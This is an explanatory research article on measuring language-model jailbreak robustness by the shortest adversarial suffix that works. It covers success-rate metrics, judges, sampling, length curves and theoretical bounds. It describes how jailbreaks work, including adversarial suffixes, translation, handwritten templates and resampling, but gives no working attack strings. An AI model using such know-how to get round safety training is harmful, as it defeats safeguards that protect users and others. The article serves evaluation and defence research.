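# Measuring jailbreak robustness by the minimal adversarial input length

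## What is a jailbreak, and why measure resistance to it by length?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is the unit the model reads, an entry in a fixed vocabulary that is usually a whole word but sometimes part of a word or a symbol. A model trained only on prediction makes a poor assistant. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, notes that such a model often answers a factual question by repeating or rewording it, and has no particular tendency to refuse a dangerous one.

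Developers therefore train the model further. They first show it instructions paired with good responses, which teaches it to do what users ask. They then collect several of its answers to the same prompt and have people compare them. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. When a request is harmful, people tend to prefer a polite "no", called a refusal, so the model learns to refuse. The training that teaches it to do this is called safety training.

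A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a role-play or a fictional frame around the request. Others use an adversarial suffix, which is text added after the request to make the model comply. When an algorithm picks the suffix's tokens, the result is often meaningless to a human reader. Because the suffix leaves the request unchanged, counting its tokens measures how much the attacker added. The minimal adversarial length is the smallest number of added tokens that can reliably jailbreak the model on a given request.

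Most studies report a different number, the attack success rate. Researchers take a list of harmful requests, run an attack on each one and collect up to K answers per request. A judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether each answer counts as a successful jailbreak. In the form that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give,

ASR = (requests with at least one successful answer among the K) / (all requests tested).

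The choice of judge can change this figure greatly. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. One attack, which translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, scored 96.0% with a judge that only looks for stock refusal phrases and 2.7% with a judge that grades how specific and convincing the answer is. The scores differ because many responses neither refused nor gave harmful help. Of the 50 final responses the researchers read from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English.

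The number of tries matters too. In the same study, the researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, without any jailbreak. These bare requests had a 0% success rate in the main benchmark, but when the researchers sampled 100 answers to each, the stricter judge found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. Loosely speaking, those are jailbreaks of length zero, so the definition of minimal length needs the word "reliably".

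### The smallest change that fools an image classifier

Measuring an attack by its size is a habit from computer vision. Image classifiers are prone to adversarial examples: someone changes a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, and the network's answer flips. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this weakness into a measurement. For an image x and a classifier f, they define the robustness of f at x as the size of the smallest change r that alters the label:

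Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x).

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of how big a change is. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual ones. The L0 norm counts how many pixels changed, regardless of how much. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it can stay small when many pixels each change a little. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

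For a linear classifier with two classes, Δ(x) has an exact formula because the boundary between the classes is flat, and the smallest change is the perpendicular step from x to that boundary. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the DeepFool algorithm replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current image, steps to the approximate boundary, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. The resulting change is very small in practice but is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

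To rank classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the size of each perturbation by the size of its image and averaged the results. On ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, the average with DeepFool was 0.0027 for a network called CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet. Fooling CaffeNet therefore took a change about 40% larger, although it made more mistakes on clean images (42.6% against 31.3%). The researchers then repeated the measurement with a cruder method, which takes a single step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and got 0.035 for CaffeNet and 0.047 for GoogLeNet. This method made both networks look more than ten times as robust as DeepFool had, and it reversed their order.

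An average throws away a lot, and the median (the change that suffices for half of the images) throws away nearly as much. The fuller picture is a curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it as

ρ(ε) = share of test images with Δ(x) > ε,

where ε is the size of change the attacker may make. The curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows. The median is the point where it passes 50%. With an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, drawing the curve is just counting. Many attacks instead work within a fixed budget, and for those *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proposes a binary search: halve the range of budgets repeatedly until the smallest one that works on each image emerges. Both recipes carry over to text almost unchanged, with tokens in place of pixel changes.

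Vision researchers have not always followed their own advice. The best-known leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), ranks classifiers by accuracy at one fixed budget. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the budget is either a change of at most 8 steps out of 255 in any pixel value or an L2 change of at most 0.5. Using one budget keeps the table simple but makes the ranking depend on that budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) argues that the choice of budget can heavily bias such comparisons. Scionis and colleagues later measured the effect by moving the budget away from RobustBench's reference value for 30 defended classifiers. Of the 20 trained on CIFAR-10, 17 shifted by at least five places in the ranking under the L2 norm. All ten ImageNet classifiers shifted by at least two places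 under L-infinity.

### What a success rate at one length hides

For text, the closest equivalent of these norms is L0. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by 3%, and the natural measure of an attack's size is the number of tokens it uses.

The length of a jailbreak suffix measures how much of the input an attacker has to control before the safety training fails. RobustBench keeps its perturbation budgets small for a different reason, which is to preserve the true label; a picture of a cat should still be a picture of a cat after the attack. A suffix doesn't raise this concern, because it leaves the harmful request unchanged. The attacker doesn't need to hide the suffix either, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) note in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* for users who attack a chatbot directly.

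Suppose a search always finds the shortest suffix that jailbreaks a model, and we run it on two hypothetical models, A and B. For every request in the test set, the shortest suffix is 3 tokens long for A and 18 for B. A study that allows suffixes of up to 20 tokens would report a 100% success rate for both, making them look equally weak.

B is harder to break than A in a way that matters to developers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible suffixes of 3 tokens and 10^90 of 18 tokens. Real attackers search more efficiently than by trying every suffix, so the gap in effort is probably far smaller than these figures suggest. Suppose B is A after another round of safety training. The training raised the length of the shortest successful suffix from 3 tokens to 18, but the 20-token test shows no improvement.

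A third invented model, C, makes things messier. On 40% of requests it falls to 2 tokens, and on the rest it needs 30.

| Tokens allowed | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Success rate on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 18 | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

C looks safest at 20 tokens, but B looks safest at 10. The median minimal length favours C (30 tokens against 18 for B), yet an attacker can break C on two requests in five with only two tokens. Only the whole column shows this. Plotting the column against the number of tokens gives a length curve, the counterpart of the accuracy curve in vision, except that the length curve rises where the vision curve falls.

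### What attack studies and benchmarks report instead

Attack studies usually fix the length in advance, and 20 tokens is a common default. Nguyen and colleagues used 20 for the suffix attack in their comparison, while Carlini and colleagues allowed 30. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) uses a starting length of 25 tokens throughout, because 25 worked best in a test of a range of lengths on one model, Gemma-7B, with a limited search budget. Longer suffixes were harder to optimise, and very long ones, of about 60 tokens, often led the model to answer an unrelated question.

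That is a sensible way to choose an attack setting, but it reveals little about the model's weakest point, because the easiest length to search need not be the shortest that works. A measured curve can also go down as length increases, because a search that must use exactly 60 tokens may do worse than one that must use exactly 25. A true length curve cannot go down, because it counts the requests that can be jailbroken with *at most* k tokens.

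Some researchers do vary the length. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) tests models against suffixes at eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens. But the paper is about a training method, and it reports the attack success rate at each length without looking for the shortest suffix that gets a model to comply with each request.

As of 2026, no standard benchmark ranks models by minimal attack length. In the most elaborate recent effort, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, once plainly and once inside known jailbreaks, and compared how often each model gave an unsafe answer. Across all the models, the unsafe share rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the Resilience Gap. Each model's grade depends on its rate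 of unsafe answers relative to a reference model, not on the length of the attack. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues don't know why; the models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them. Their automated judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones, so the absolute rates deserve some caution. The other benchmarks they survey use success rates and scores for the quality of the harmful answer, and none ranks models by length.

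*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) counts tokens to measure the resources an attack uses. Its "attack overhead" adds up every token that goes into and comes out of the models during an attack, including any helper model the attacker uses. An attack could use millions of tokens to find a five-token suffix.

Other evaluators grade difficulty by time or money, because a yes-or-no result doesn't separate models that can all be jailbroken. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that every frontier system his team had tested could be jailbroken, but that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months (Davies's talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, 2025). In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each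 one reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

The hours or dollars needed to jailbreak a model are closer to what a defender worries about than the number of tokens in the attack. But they depend on who is attacking, with which tools and at what prices, so measurements of them go out of date as attacks improve. Minimal length depends on the model, the request and the standard of success. A better attack may find a shorter input than was previously known, which lowers the estimate of the minimal length but doesn't change the minimal length itself.

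The drawback is that a search gives only an upper bound on the minimum length, because a shorter suffix might also work. These bounds can be loose. In image classification, a defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that succeeded on every image. Text searches also miss inputs that work. Carlini and colleagues used brute force to find inputs of 2 to 20 tokens that made GPT-2, a small early language model, produce particular rare outputs. They then tested whether two search methods could find inputs that produced the same outputs. The better method solved 11.1% of the tests, or 30.6% when given ten times as many tokens to work with.

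## How should the minimal adversarial length be defined?

An attacker needs only one suffix that works and rarely cares how long it is. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, accordingly states the problem as a search in which every solution is as good as any other:

find s such that J(M(x + s)) = 1.

Here x is the harmful request, s is the suffix, M(x + s) is the model's answer to both, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. To measure robustness, we need the shortest s that produces a jailbreak. We also have to account for chance, since a chatbot normally picks each token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. The same input can therefore get a refusal on the first try and a harmful answer on the second.

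So let P(x, s) be the probability that the judge marks the model's answer to x + s as a harmful answer to x. The minimal adversarial length is

L(x) = min |s| subject to P(x, s) ≥ τ,

where |s| is the number of tokens in s and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the bare request already reaches the threshold, L(x) = 0. If no text of any length reaches it, L(x) = ∞.

The definition requires "a harmful answer to x", so the judge needs both the original request and the answer. Added text can make the answer drift to another subject, and a judge that receives only the answer may still accept it. The judge in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* receives both, but Robey's receives only the answer.

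Research on memorisation already uses a quantity very close to L(x). *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng et al., 2024) tests whether a model has memorised a passage y from its training data by searching for the shortest prompt that makes the model output y word for word. The passage counts as memorised if that prompt has fewer tokens than y. This length is easier to define than the one for jailbreaks because an exact match needs no judge. The paper also uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt has only one answer, P is either 0 or 1, and τ is not needed.

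One of their examples also shows how much L(x) depends on the set-up. Two added tokens made a Llama 2 chat model produce a particular famous quotation. The researchers then banned famous quotes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The two tokens stopped working, but a new search found another short addition that worked. L(x) therefore describes a model together with its system prompt, its sampling settings, the judge and τ, because changing any of these can change the length.

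### What "reliably" means

The choice of τ depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues point out that p = 1% gives about a 60% chance of success within 90 tries. By the same formula, an attacker who wants a 90% chance of success in 100 tries needs a suffix with p of about 2.3%. A threshold of 0.9 therefore suits an attacker who has one try, and a threshold of 0.02 suits one who can keep asking. Lowering τ can only shorten L(x) or leave it unchanged, since any suffix that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one.

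Sampling about three answers per prompt is reasonable for catching common failures, but it would miss rare ones. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) sampled up to five answers per prompt from several small models and counted a prompt as jailbroken if any answer was harmful. The measured success rate rose with the number of answers, and most of the rise had come by about the third. However, three answers have only a 3% chance of revealing a failure that happens 1% of the time.

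Requests also differ from one another. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own success probability and fit a curve to how these probabilities are spread. The share of requests jailbroken within N tries then comes out as roughly

1 − C · N^(−α),

where the constants C and α depend on the attack, the model and the judge. With 100 tries per request, the researchers could predict the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found a reversal. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a rival on a single try and better by the fifteenth. If the number of tries can reorder attacks, the choice of τ could plausibly reorder models ranked by minimal length,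 so a reported length should always come with its τ.

A researcher can only estimate P from a sample of answers. Suppose the aim is to show that a suffix works more than 90% of the time. If its true success rate were 90% or lower, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be at most 0.9^29, or about 0.047, so 29 straight successes establish a rate above 0.9 with 95% confidence. Twenty-eight are not quite enough (0.052). If one of the answers is a failure, the test needs 46 answers. A lower threshold needs far fewer answers, and five successes in a row are enough to show a rate above 0.5 with the same confidence.

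Lucky samples and judge errors can both make this test unreliable. A suffix that works 80% of the time has a 0.15% chance of passing, so if a search tries a thousand such suffixes, one or two would pass on average. The 29 answers therefore have to be new ones, sampled after the search has settled on its candidate. If the judge mistakes a translated request for a harmful answer, as the refusal-phrase judge did in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, it may well do so 29 times in a row, and the suffix would pass without producing a harmful answer.

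### The length curve

A single request says little about a model, so we need a set of them. The length curve is

F(k) = share of requests with L(x) ≤ k.

For example, if five requests had minimal lengths of 0, 2, 3, 9 and ∞ tokens, the curve of success rate against length would start at 20%, rise to 40% at two tokens, 60% at three and 80% at nine, and stay there. The median minimal length would be 3 tokens, but the mean would be infinite because no adversarial input of any length works on the last request.

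The starting point F(0) is the share of requests that the model answers without any adversarial input. It can differ a lot between models. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 bare requests to three models, their stricter judge counted harmful answers to 24% of them from Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, and to none from Llama 2 or Qwen3. F(0) also depends on what counts as success. When one success in 100 answers was enough, Llama 2 reached 50%, or 100% with the judge that looks for refusal phrases. At 100%, every request would have a minimal length of zero, so there would be nothing left to measure.

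The convention for zeros and infinities comes from image classification. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), a study of handwritten digits, assigns a perturbation size of 0 to images the classifier already gets wrong and ∞ to images on which the attack fails. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) follows the same rule and notes that the median is infinite if the attack fails on more than half of the images.

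An infinity of this kind can be badly misleading. Schott and colleagues tested a classifier that had gone through adversarial training, which means it was trained on attacked images. Its median under the L2 norm was infinite against a simple one-step attack, but 1.4 against all of their attacks together. Similarly, a failed search for adversarial text shows only that this search found nothing, whereas L(x) = ∞ means that no text would work. A table of measured lengths should distinguish these cases, for instance by writing "above 40" when a search tried everything it could up to 40 tokens and gave up.

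The median also mixes up how willing a model is to answer with how easily it breaks. If a model answers half of the requests unaided, its median is 0 however well it defends the rest. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, instead uses the "half-distortion", the size of change that halves the classifier's initial accuracy. The text version would be the length at which the share of resisted requests falls to half its value at k = 0. For a model that initially resists 76% of requests, as Vicuna roughly did, that is the length at which it resists 38%.

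### "At most k" and "exactly k"

F(k) can't decrease as k grows, but the success rate at exactly k tokens can. Most experiments report this success rate, and for Gemma-7B it fell beyond 25 tokens.

Even a perfect search could show a dip, so the difficulty of optimising long suffixes is not the only possible cause. Under the "exactly k" definition, the curve need not rise with k, because a 5-token suffix may work when no 6-token suffix does. Adding a token to the working suffix might spoil its effect.

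Researchers can convert one kind of curve to the other if they keep the results for each request. Suppose a search on ten requests breaks requests 1 to 4 with suffixes of 5 tokens, and requests 3 to 6 with suffixes of 10. The success rate is 40% at both lengths, but the search has broken six different requests with suffixes of 10 tokens or fewer, so the length curve at 10 tokens is at least 60%. A reader with only the two published averages could tell only that this number lies somewhere between 40% and 80%.

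The 60% figure is a lower bound because the lengths that attacks find are only upper bounds on L(x). The curve drawn from these lengths lies on or below the true one, so the model can look stronger than it is. Scionis and colleagues have the same problem with images and tighten the estimate by running many attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each image.

### Controllability, a near relative

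Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, offers a definition that looks different but turns out to be almost the same curve upside down. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, start from a piece of text x₀ and ask which outputs a person could obtain by placing a prompt in front of it. They call the outputs obtainable with at most k tokens the reachable set, R^k(x₀). Given a collection of pairs, each with a text x₀ and a target output y, a model is k-ε controllable if

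Pr[y ∉ R^k(x₀)] ≤ ε.

A model is k-ε controllable if prompts of at most k tokens can make it produce all but at most a share ε of the targets. For example, a 10-0.05 controllable model can be made to produce at least 95% of the targets, each with a suitable prompt of ten tokens or fewer. If ε(k) is the smallest ε that satisfies this definition for a given k, then 1 − ε(k) is a length curve, with "produces the target" in place of "gives a harmful answer".

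That replacement matters because a target is one exact output, and a single token in the researchers' experiments, whereas a jailbreak succeeds with any of the many answers that a judge would call harmful. A model could therefore be highly controllable in this sense without being easy to jailbreak, because getting it to output one chosen word is very different from getting a page of usable instructions. Greedy decoding again removes the need for τ.

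Bhargava and colleagues also rule out a trivial solution, in which the person writes the desired output directly into the text and the model contributes nothing. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a similar example for jailbreaks, in which an attacker asks a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker has supplied. This reveals no meaningful weakness. Minimal length excludes most such cases because the supplied text counts towards |s|. It doesn't exclude them when the harmful answer is short, such as a single abusive sentence, so for those requests the definition needs an extra rule that s may not contain the answer.

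### What counts as added text

The definition so far takes s to be a suffix, made of any tokens and tailored to one request. These conditions can be changed, and any change that gives the attacker more freedom will either shorten the minimal length or leave it the same.

**What to count.** Counting the total number of tokens, request included, is a poor option for suffixes because it makes long requests look hard to jailbreak. Counting only added tokens breaks down when an attack rewrites or translates the request, since nothing is left to add to. An edit count handles both: it is the number of tokens that the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. A suffix of k tokens costs k edits, so the minimal number of edits is never greater than L(x). (Characters are another possible unit, with problems of their own.)

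The count must include everything the attacker writes, whatever the unit. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, the 25-token suffix comes at the end of a handwritten template of more than 200 words. The template alone jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo on all 50 test requests. Counting only the suffix would understate the attack's length by a factor of about ten.

The minimal length can depend on where the attacker may insert text. Bhargava and colleagues place their prompts before the text, while most jailbreak research places them after the request. The minimal length for one position does not bound that for the other. An attacker who may insert text anywhere never needs a longer input than one confined to either end. Some interfaces also let the user write the first words of the model's answer. This is a very different power from adding to the question, so a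 study should state whether it allows this.

An attacker can use the shortest suffixes when each is tailored to one request. A universal suffix must work on every request, so it is at least as long as the longest of the individual minimal lengths. In practice, suffixes vary in how many requests they work on. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) measures the success rate of 1,200 suffixes over 741 requests on one small model. Each suffix was optimised for a single request, but most jailbroke at least 2% of the 741, so they transferred to requests they weren't designed for, some much better than others. A universal length curve would plot the highest success rate that any single suffix of at most k tokens can reach. It lies on or below F(k) everywhere, because any request that the shared suffix breaks has a minimal length of k or less.

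**Any text or only fluent text.** The available numbers don't show that jailbreaks have to be much longer when s must read as natural language, even though this requirement rules out most token sequences. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports additions that read naturally and average under 3 tokens on every model tested. The average covers only successful prompts, so harder requests may be missing from it. Still, each addition that passes the test for reliability gives an upper bound on both the fluent and the unrestricted minimal length for its request.

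The digit classifiers tested by Schott and colleagues show how much these choices could matter. Their adversarially trained network had learned to resist small changes spread over all pixels. Under the L-infinity norm, it kept 88% accuracy at the standard budget, while an ordinary network kept 0%. But when the researchers counted changed pixels instead, a median of 4 was enough to fool it, compared with 9 for the ordinary network. Similarly, a language model trained to resist suffixes might look much more robust than an ordinary model when measured by suffix length, yet be no more robust, or even less, against text placed before the request. Whether one length predicts another therefore needs to be checked.

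### Where the comparison with norms breaks down

In vision, limiting a perturbation to a small norm preserves the image's true label. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have no equivalent limit, because giving harmful help is wrong whatever the input. The attacker may therefore use any input of any length.

This objection is strong against benchmarks that set a fixed budget of 20 tokens, but weaker against minimal length, which sets no limit and records how much text the attacker needed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing image classifiers, advises reporting the size of the change for attacks without a budget, since their success rate should always be 100%. But Rando and colleagues are right that something is lost. A vision researcher can defend a budget of 8 steps out of 255 because people barely notice the change, while no similar argument makes 12 tokens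 a pass and 11 a fail. By itself, minimal length can show little more than that one model takes more text to break than another, or that a model has improved since last year.

A short attack also isn't necessarily hard to notice, unlike a small change to an image. Even a one-token suffix is visible to anyone reading the prompt, and three tokens of gibberish may stand out more to a person or a filter than 300 words of polite prose.

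Adding text to a request can change what it asks, even if every original word is still there. For example, if "in a cartoon for small children" is added to a request for instructions on picking a lock, an honest answer is now mostly harmless. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* raises this concern because it uses very short additions, and one of its examples changes the tone in which the model should reply. The judge has to decide whether a reply in that tone still gives the harmful help. For images, the small norm of the perturbation was what kept the meaning from changing, but for text this check falls to the judge.

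Suffixes of equal length can also differ greatly in effect. The researchers made all 1,200 suffixes with one method and the same settings, but their success rates still varied widely. This alone doesn't rule out measuring robustness by length, because two changes of equal size to an image can differ just as much in effect, and taking the minimum picks out the most effective one in both cases.

More fundamentally, images allow a gradual search. Schott and colleagues could take a successful attack, move it part of the way back towards the original picture, and repeat until they found the point where the label flips. There is no comparable path between a request and the same request with a suffix. Half of a working suffix may do nothing, and Robey and colleagues found that random changes to 10% of a suffix's characters could push the attack success rate below 1%. So a researcher who finds a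 working 12-token suffix learns very little about whether an 11-token one exists.

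## What does theory predict about the length an attacker needs?

A simple counting argument suggests that the shortest jailbreak may be only a few tokens long. Take one request, and suppose that a random string added to it jailbreaks the model with probability q. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^k strings of k tokens, so about q · V^k of them should work. That number reaches 1 when

k = log(1/q) / log V.

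With q = 10^−12 and V = 32,000, the formula gives 2.7, so about 3 tokens should be enough. There are 3.3 × 10^13 three-token strings, and about 33 of them should work. Of the billion two-token strings, the expected number that work is 0.001. By this argument, a short jailbreak should exist, but an attacker guessing at random would still need about a trillion tries to find one.

We can also do this calculation in bits. An attacker who picks k tokens has k · log₂V bits of control. Three tokens from this vocabulary give about 45 bits, more than the roughly 40 needed to single out a one-in-a-trillion string.

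Minimal length is a coarse measure because it depends on the logarithm of q. Suppose more safety training makes working strings a million times rarer, so that q falls to 10^−18. A random guesser then needs a million times more attempts, but the predicted length rises by only 1.3 tokens. Each extra token corresponds to a 32,000-fold drop in q, so two models with the same minimal length can differ by a factor of thousands in how rare their jailbreaks are.

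The formula's prediction depends on q, which is hard to determine. If q is the share of three-token strings that work, the formula predicts nothing, because we would have to test those strings to learn q. It makes a prediction only if we measure q on longer random strings, say of 20 tokens, and assume that it stays the same at three. That assumption is doubtful, since three tokens may be too few to change the model's behavior, whichever tokens they are.

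The argument also assumes that working strings occur independently of one another. If they cluster, for example because they all contain one particular word, there could be thousands of working three-token strings or none, even if the average is 33.

The probability q also differs between requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that retry many random variations of a request, estimates a separate difficulty for each request, though for some it could only set a lower limit. If three requests had q of 10^−4, 10^−12 and 10^−30, their predicted lengths would be 1, 3 and 7 tokens. Putting the average of the three probabilities into the formula would give 1 token, because the easiest request accounts for almost all of the average.

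The estimate is close to the average length of the additions in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, which is under 3 tokens. Without a value of q for each model, though, the match could be a coincidence.

### How much bad text tips a model

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reach a similar formula from a different direction. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. With no prompt, the bad source has a small weight α. A prompt changes the weights, because the model adapts to the text in front of it. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad source against the good one are

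α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s),

where P₋(s) and P₊(s) are the probabilities that the bad and the good source would produce s. Text that is much likelier to come from the bad source therefore raises that source's weight.

Let β be the least that one sentence from the bad source adds, on average, to the logarithm of these odds. The odds start near α, so they become even after about log(1/α)/β sentences. The full theorem adds two small terms. A misaligning prompt exists with a length, in sentences, of

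(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4),

where ε is how far the model's behaviour may still be from the bad source's. As in the counting formula, the length is the logarithm of a rarity divided by the effect of one unit of text.

The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions, that the bad source stays bad whatever prompt comes first and that the two sources stay at least β apart per sentence however long the text gets. Behaviour here means a score between −1 and +1 for the next sentence, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a page of harmful instructions.

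Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to be disagreeable as a stand-in. They then fed text from the copy to the original model one sentence at a time. Their fitted value of log(1/α)/β was 3, and the original model began to turn disagreeable after roughly three sentences. That may be about 50 tokens, far more than the counting estimate, but the text was ordinary prose that nobody had optimised to be short.

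Under the formula, safety training could also shorten the prompt an attacker needs. In the same experiment on a model without safety training, the estimated β was about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would raise β. Across their experiments, log(1/α) ranged from 18 to 30 and β from 5 to 20. An attacker would need about 3.6 sentences against a model with values of 18 and 5, but only 1.5 against one with 30 and 20, even though the second model's bad behaviour starts out far rarer.

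Developers often put protective instructions in the system prompt. For a system prompt of n sentences, the guaranteed length grows by about

(β′/β) · n + (σ/β) · √(n/δ) + 1,

where β′ is the most that one protective sentence can push the odds back, σ measures how much the effect varies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. This assumes that the system prompt is itself typical text from the good source. With the measured values (β = 20, β′ = 30, σ² = 50) and δ = 0.1, ten protective sentences add 15 sentences through the first term and 3.5 through the second. The growth is essentially linear. In the experiment, the default system prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence.

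The theorem proves that a prompt of this length is sufficient, not that it is necessary, although the paper says the attacker's prompt "must" have this length. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the lengths are upper bounds and that shorter prompts may work. Wolf and colleagues also suggest that limiting prompt length might act as a guardrail for a well-aligned model. An upper bound can't support this suggestion, because an optimised prompt could be much shorter than the one in the proof.

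A defender can also sample several answers and release only the best-behaved one. This increases the guaranteed length by log(n)/β, where n is now the number of answers. To keep good answers out of the sample, the attacker must make them about n times rarer, and each extra sentence makes them rarer by a constant factor. With β = 20, sampling 1,000 answers adds about a third of a sentence, and with β = 5 it adds 1.4 sentences. This seems a small gain for a thousandfold increase in computation.

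Attackers can also resample the model's response. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) predicts that, as the number of tries grows, the success rate rises slowly if the injected prompt is short, while the chance of failure falls exponentially if it is long.

### A lower bound for a single layer

A defender would like the reverse of these results, a length below which no attack can work. Proofs that jailbreaks always exist don't provide one. For example, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that for any set of guardrails, some prompt will evade them, but it doesn't give that prompt's length.

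Bhargava and colleagues prove a lower bound, but only for one component of a language model, the attention layer. This layer takes one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and, at each position, outputs a weighted average of transformed input vectors. In their Self-Attention Control Theorem, the attacker supplies k of the input vectors and fixed text supplies the rest. The attacker wants the layer to produce one exact set of output vectors at the positions of the fixed text.

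The fixed text alone would produce some output of its own. Split that output into a part that points along the target and a part at right angles to it. To hit the target, the attacker's tokens have to cancel the second part completely. Each token can contribute only so much, because its vector has a limited size and it can attract only a limited share of the weight in the average. The target is therefore unreachable if, at any position,

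D > k · γ,

where D is the length of the part at right angles and γ is a constant that depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the cap on the size of the attacker's vectors. If D = 10 and γ = 3, no attacker with three tokens can reach the target, because 3 × 3 = 9. Four tokens might be enough, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

The size cap is a mild assumption for ordinary prompts, since a finite vocabulary has a largest vector. But γ grows exponentially with the cap, and for a layer with large weights, γ could be so big that the theorem excludes nothing, even at one token.

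Even a useful bound for one layer wouldn't bound a whole model, for several reasons:

- A jailbreak doesn't need any particular set of vectors inside the model. If one internal state is out of reach, another may lead to the same answer.
- The theorem treats the text that the attacker doesn't control as fixed. After the first layer this is no longer true, because the vectors for that text already carry the attacker's influence into the second layer.
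- Models in the GPT style let each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A suffix therefore can't change the outputs at the positions of the request, which are the outputs that the theorem covers.
- Real models wrap each attention layer in other operations, including a residual connection, which adds the layer's input back to its output.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that attention alone can leave a whole region of outputs out of reach, but that this limit disappears once the layer has a residual connection and a normalisation step that rescales its input to a standard size. The rescaling keeps the layer's own contribution within bounds, while the residual connection passes the original input through whatever its size, so some input exists for every possible output.

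They demonstrated this on GPT-2 by finding input vectors that made the final layer spell out a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published in 2025, years after the model was trained. In the proof, the attacker can choose any input vectors, but a person typing a prompt can only choose from the vocabulary, so, as Jiang and Haghtalab point out, their result does not directly cover prompt attacks.

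Bhargava and colleagues say that extending the theorem from attention to complete transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up these models, is an open problem. For now, the theorem gives no usable lower bound on the length of a jailbreak.

### Counting bits in small models

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) tested the counting idea on models with between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters. These were small even for 2023, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

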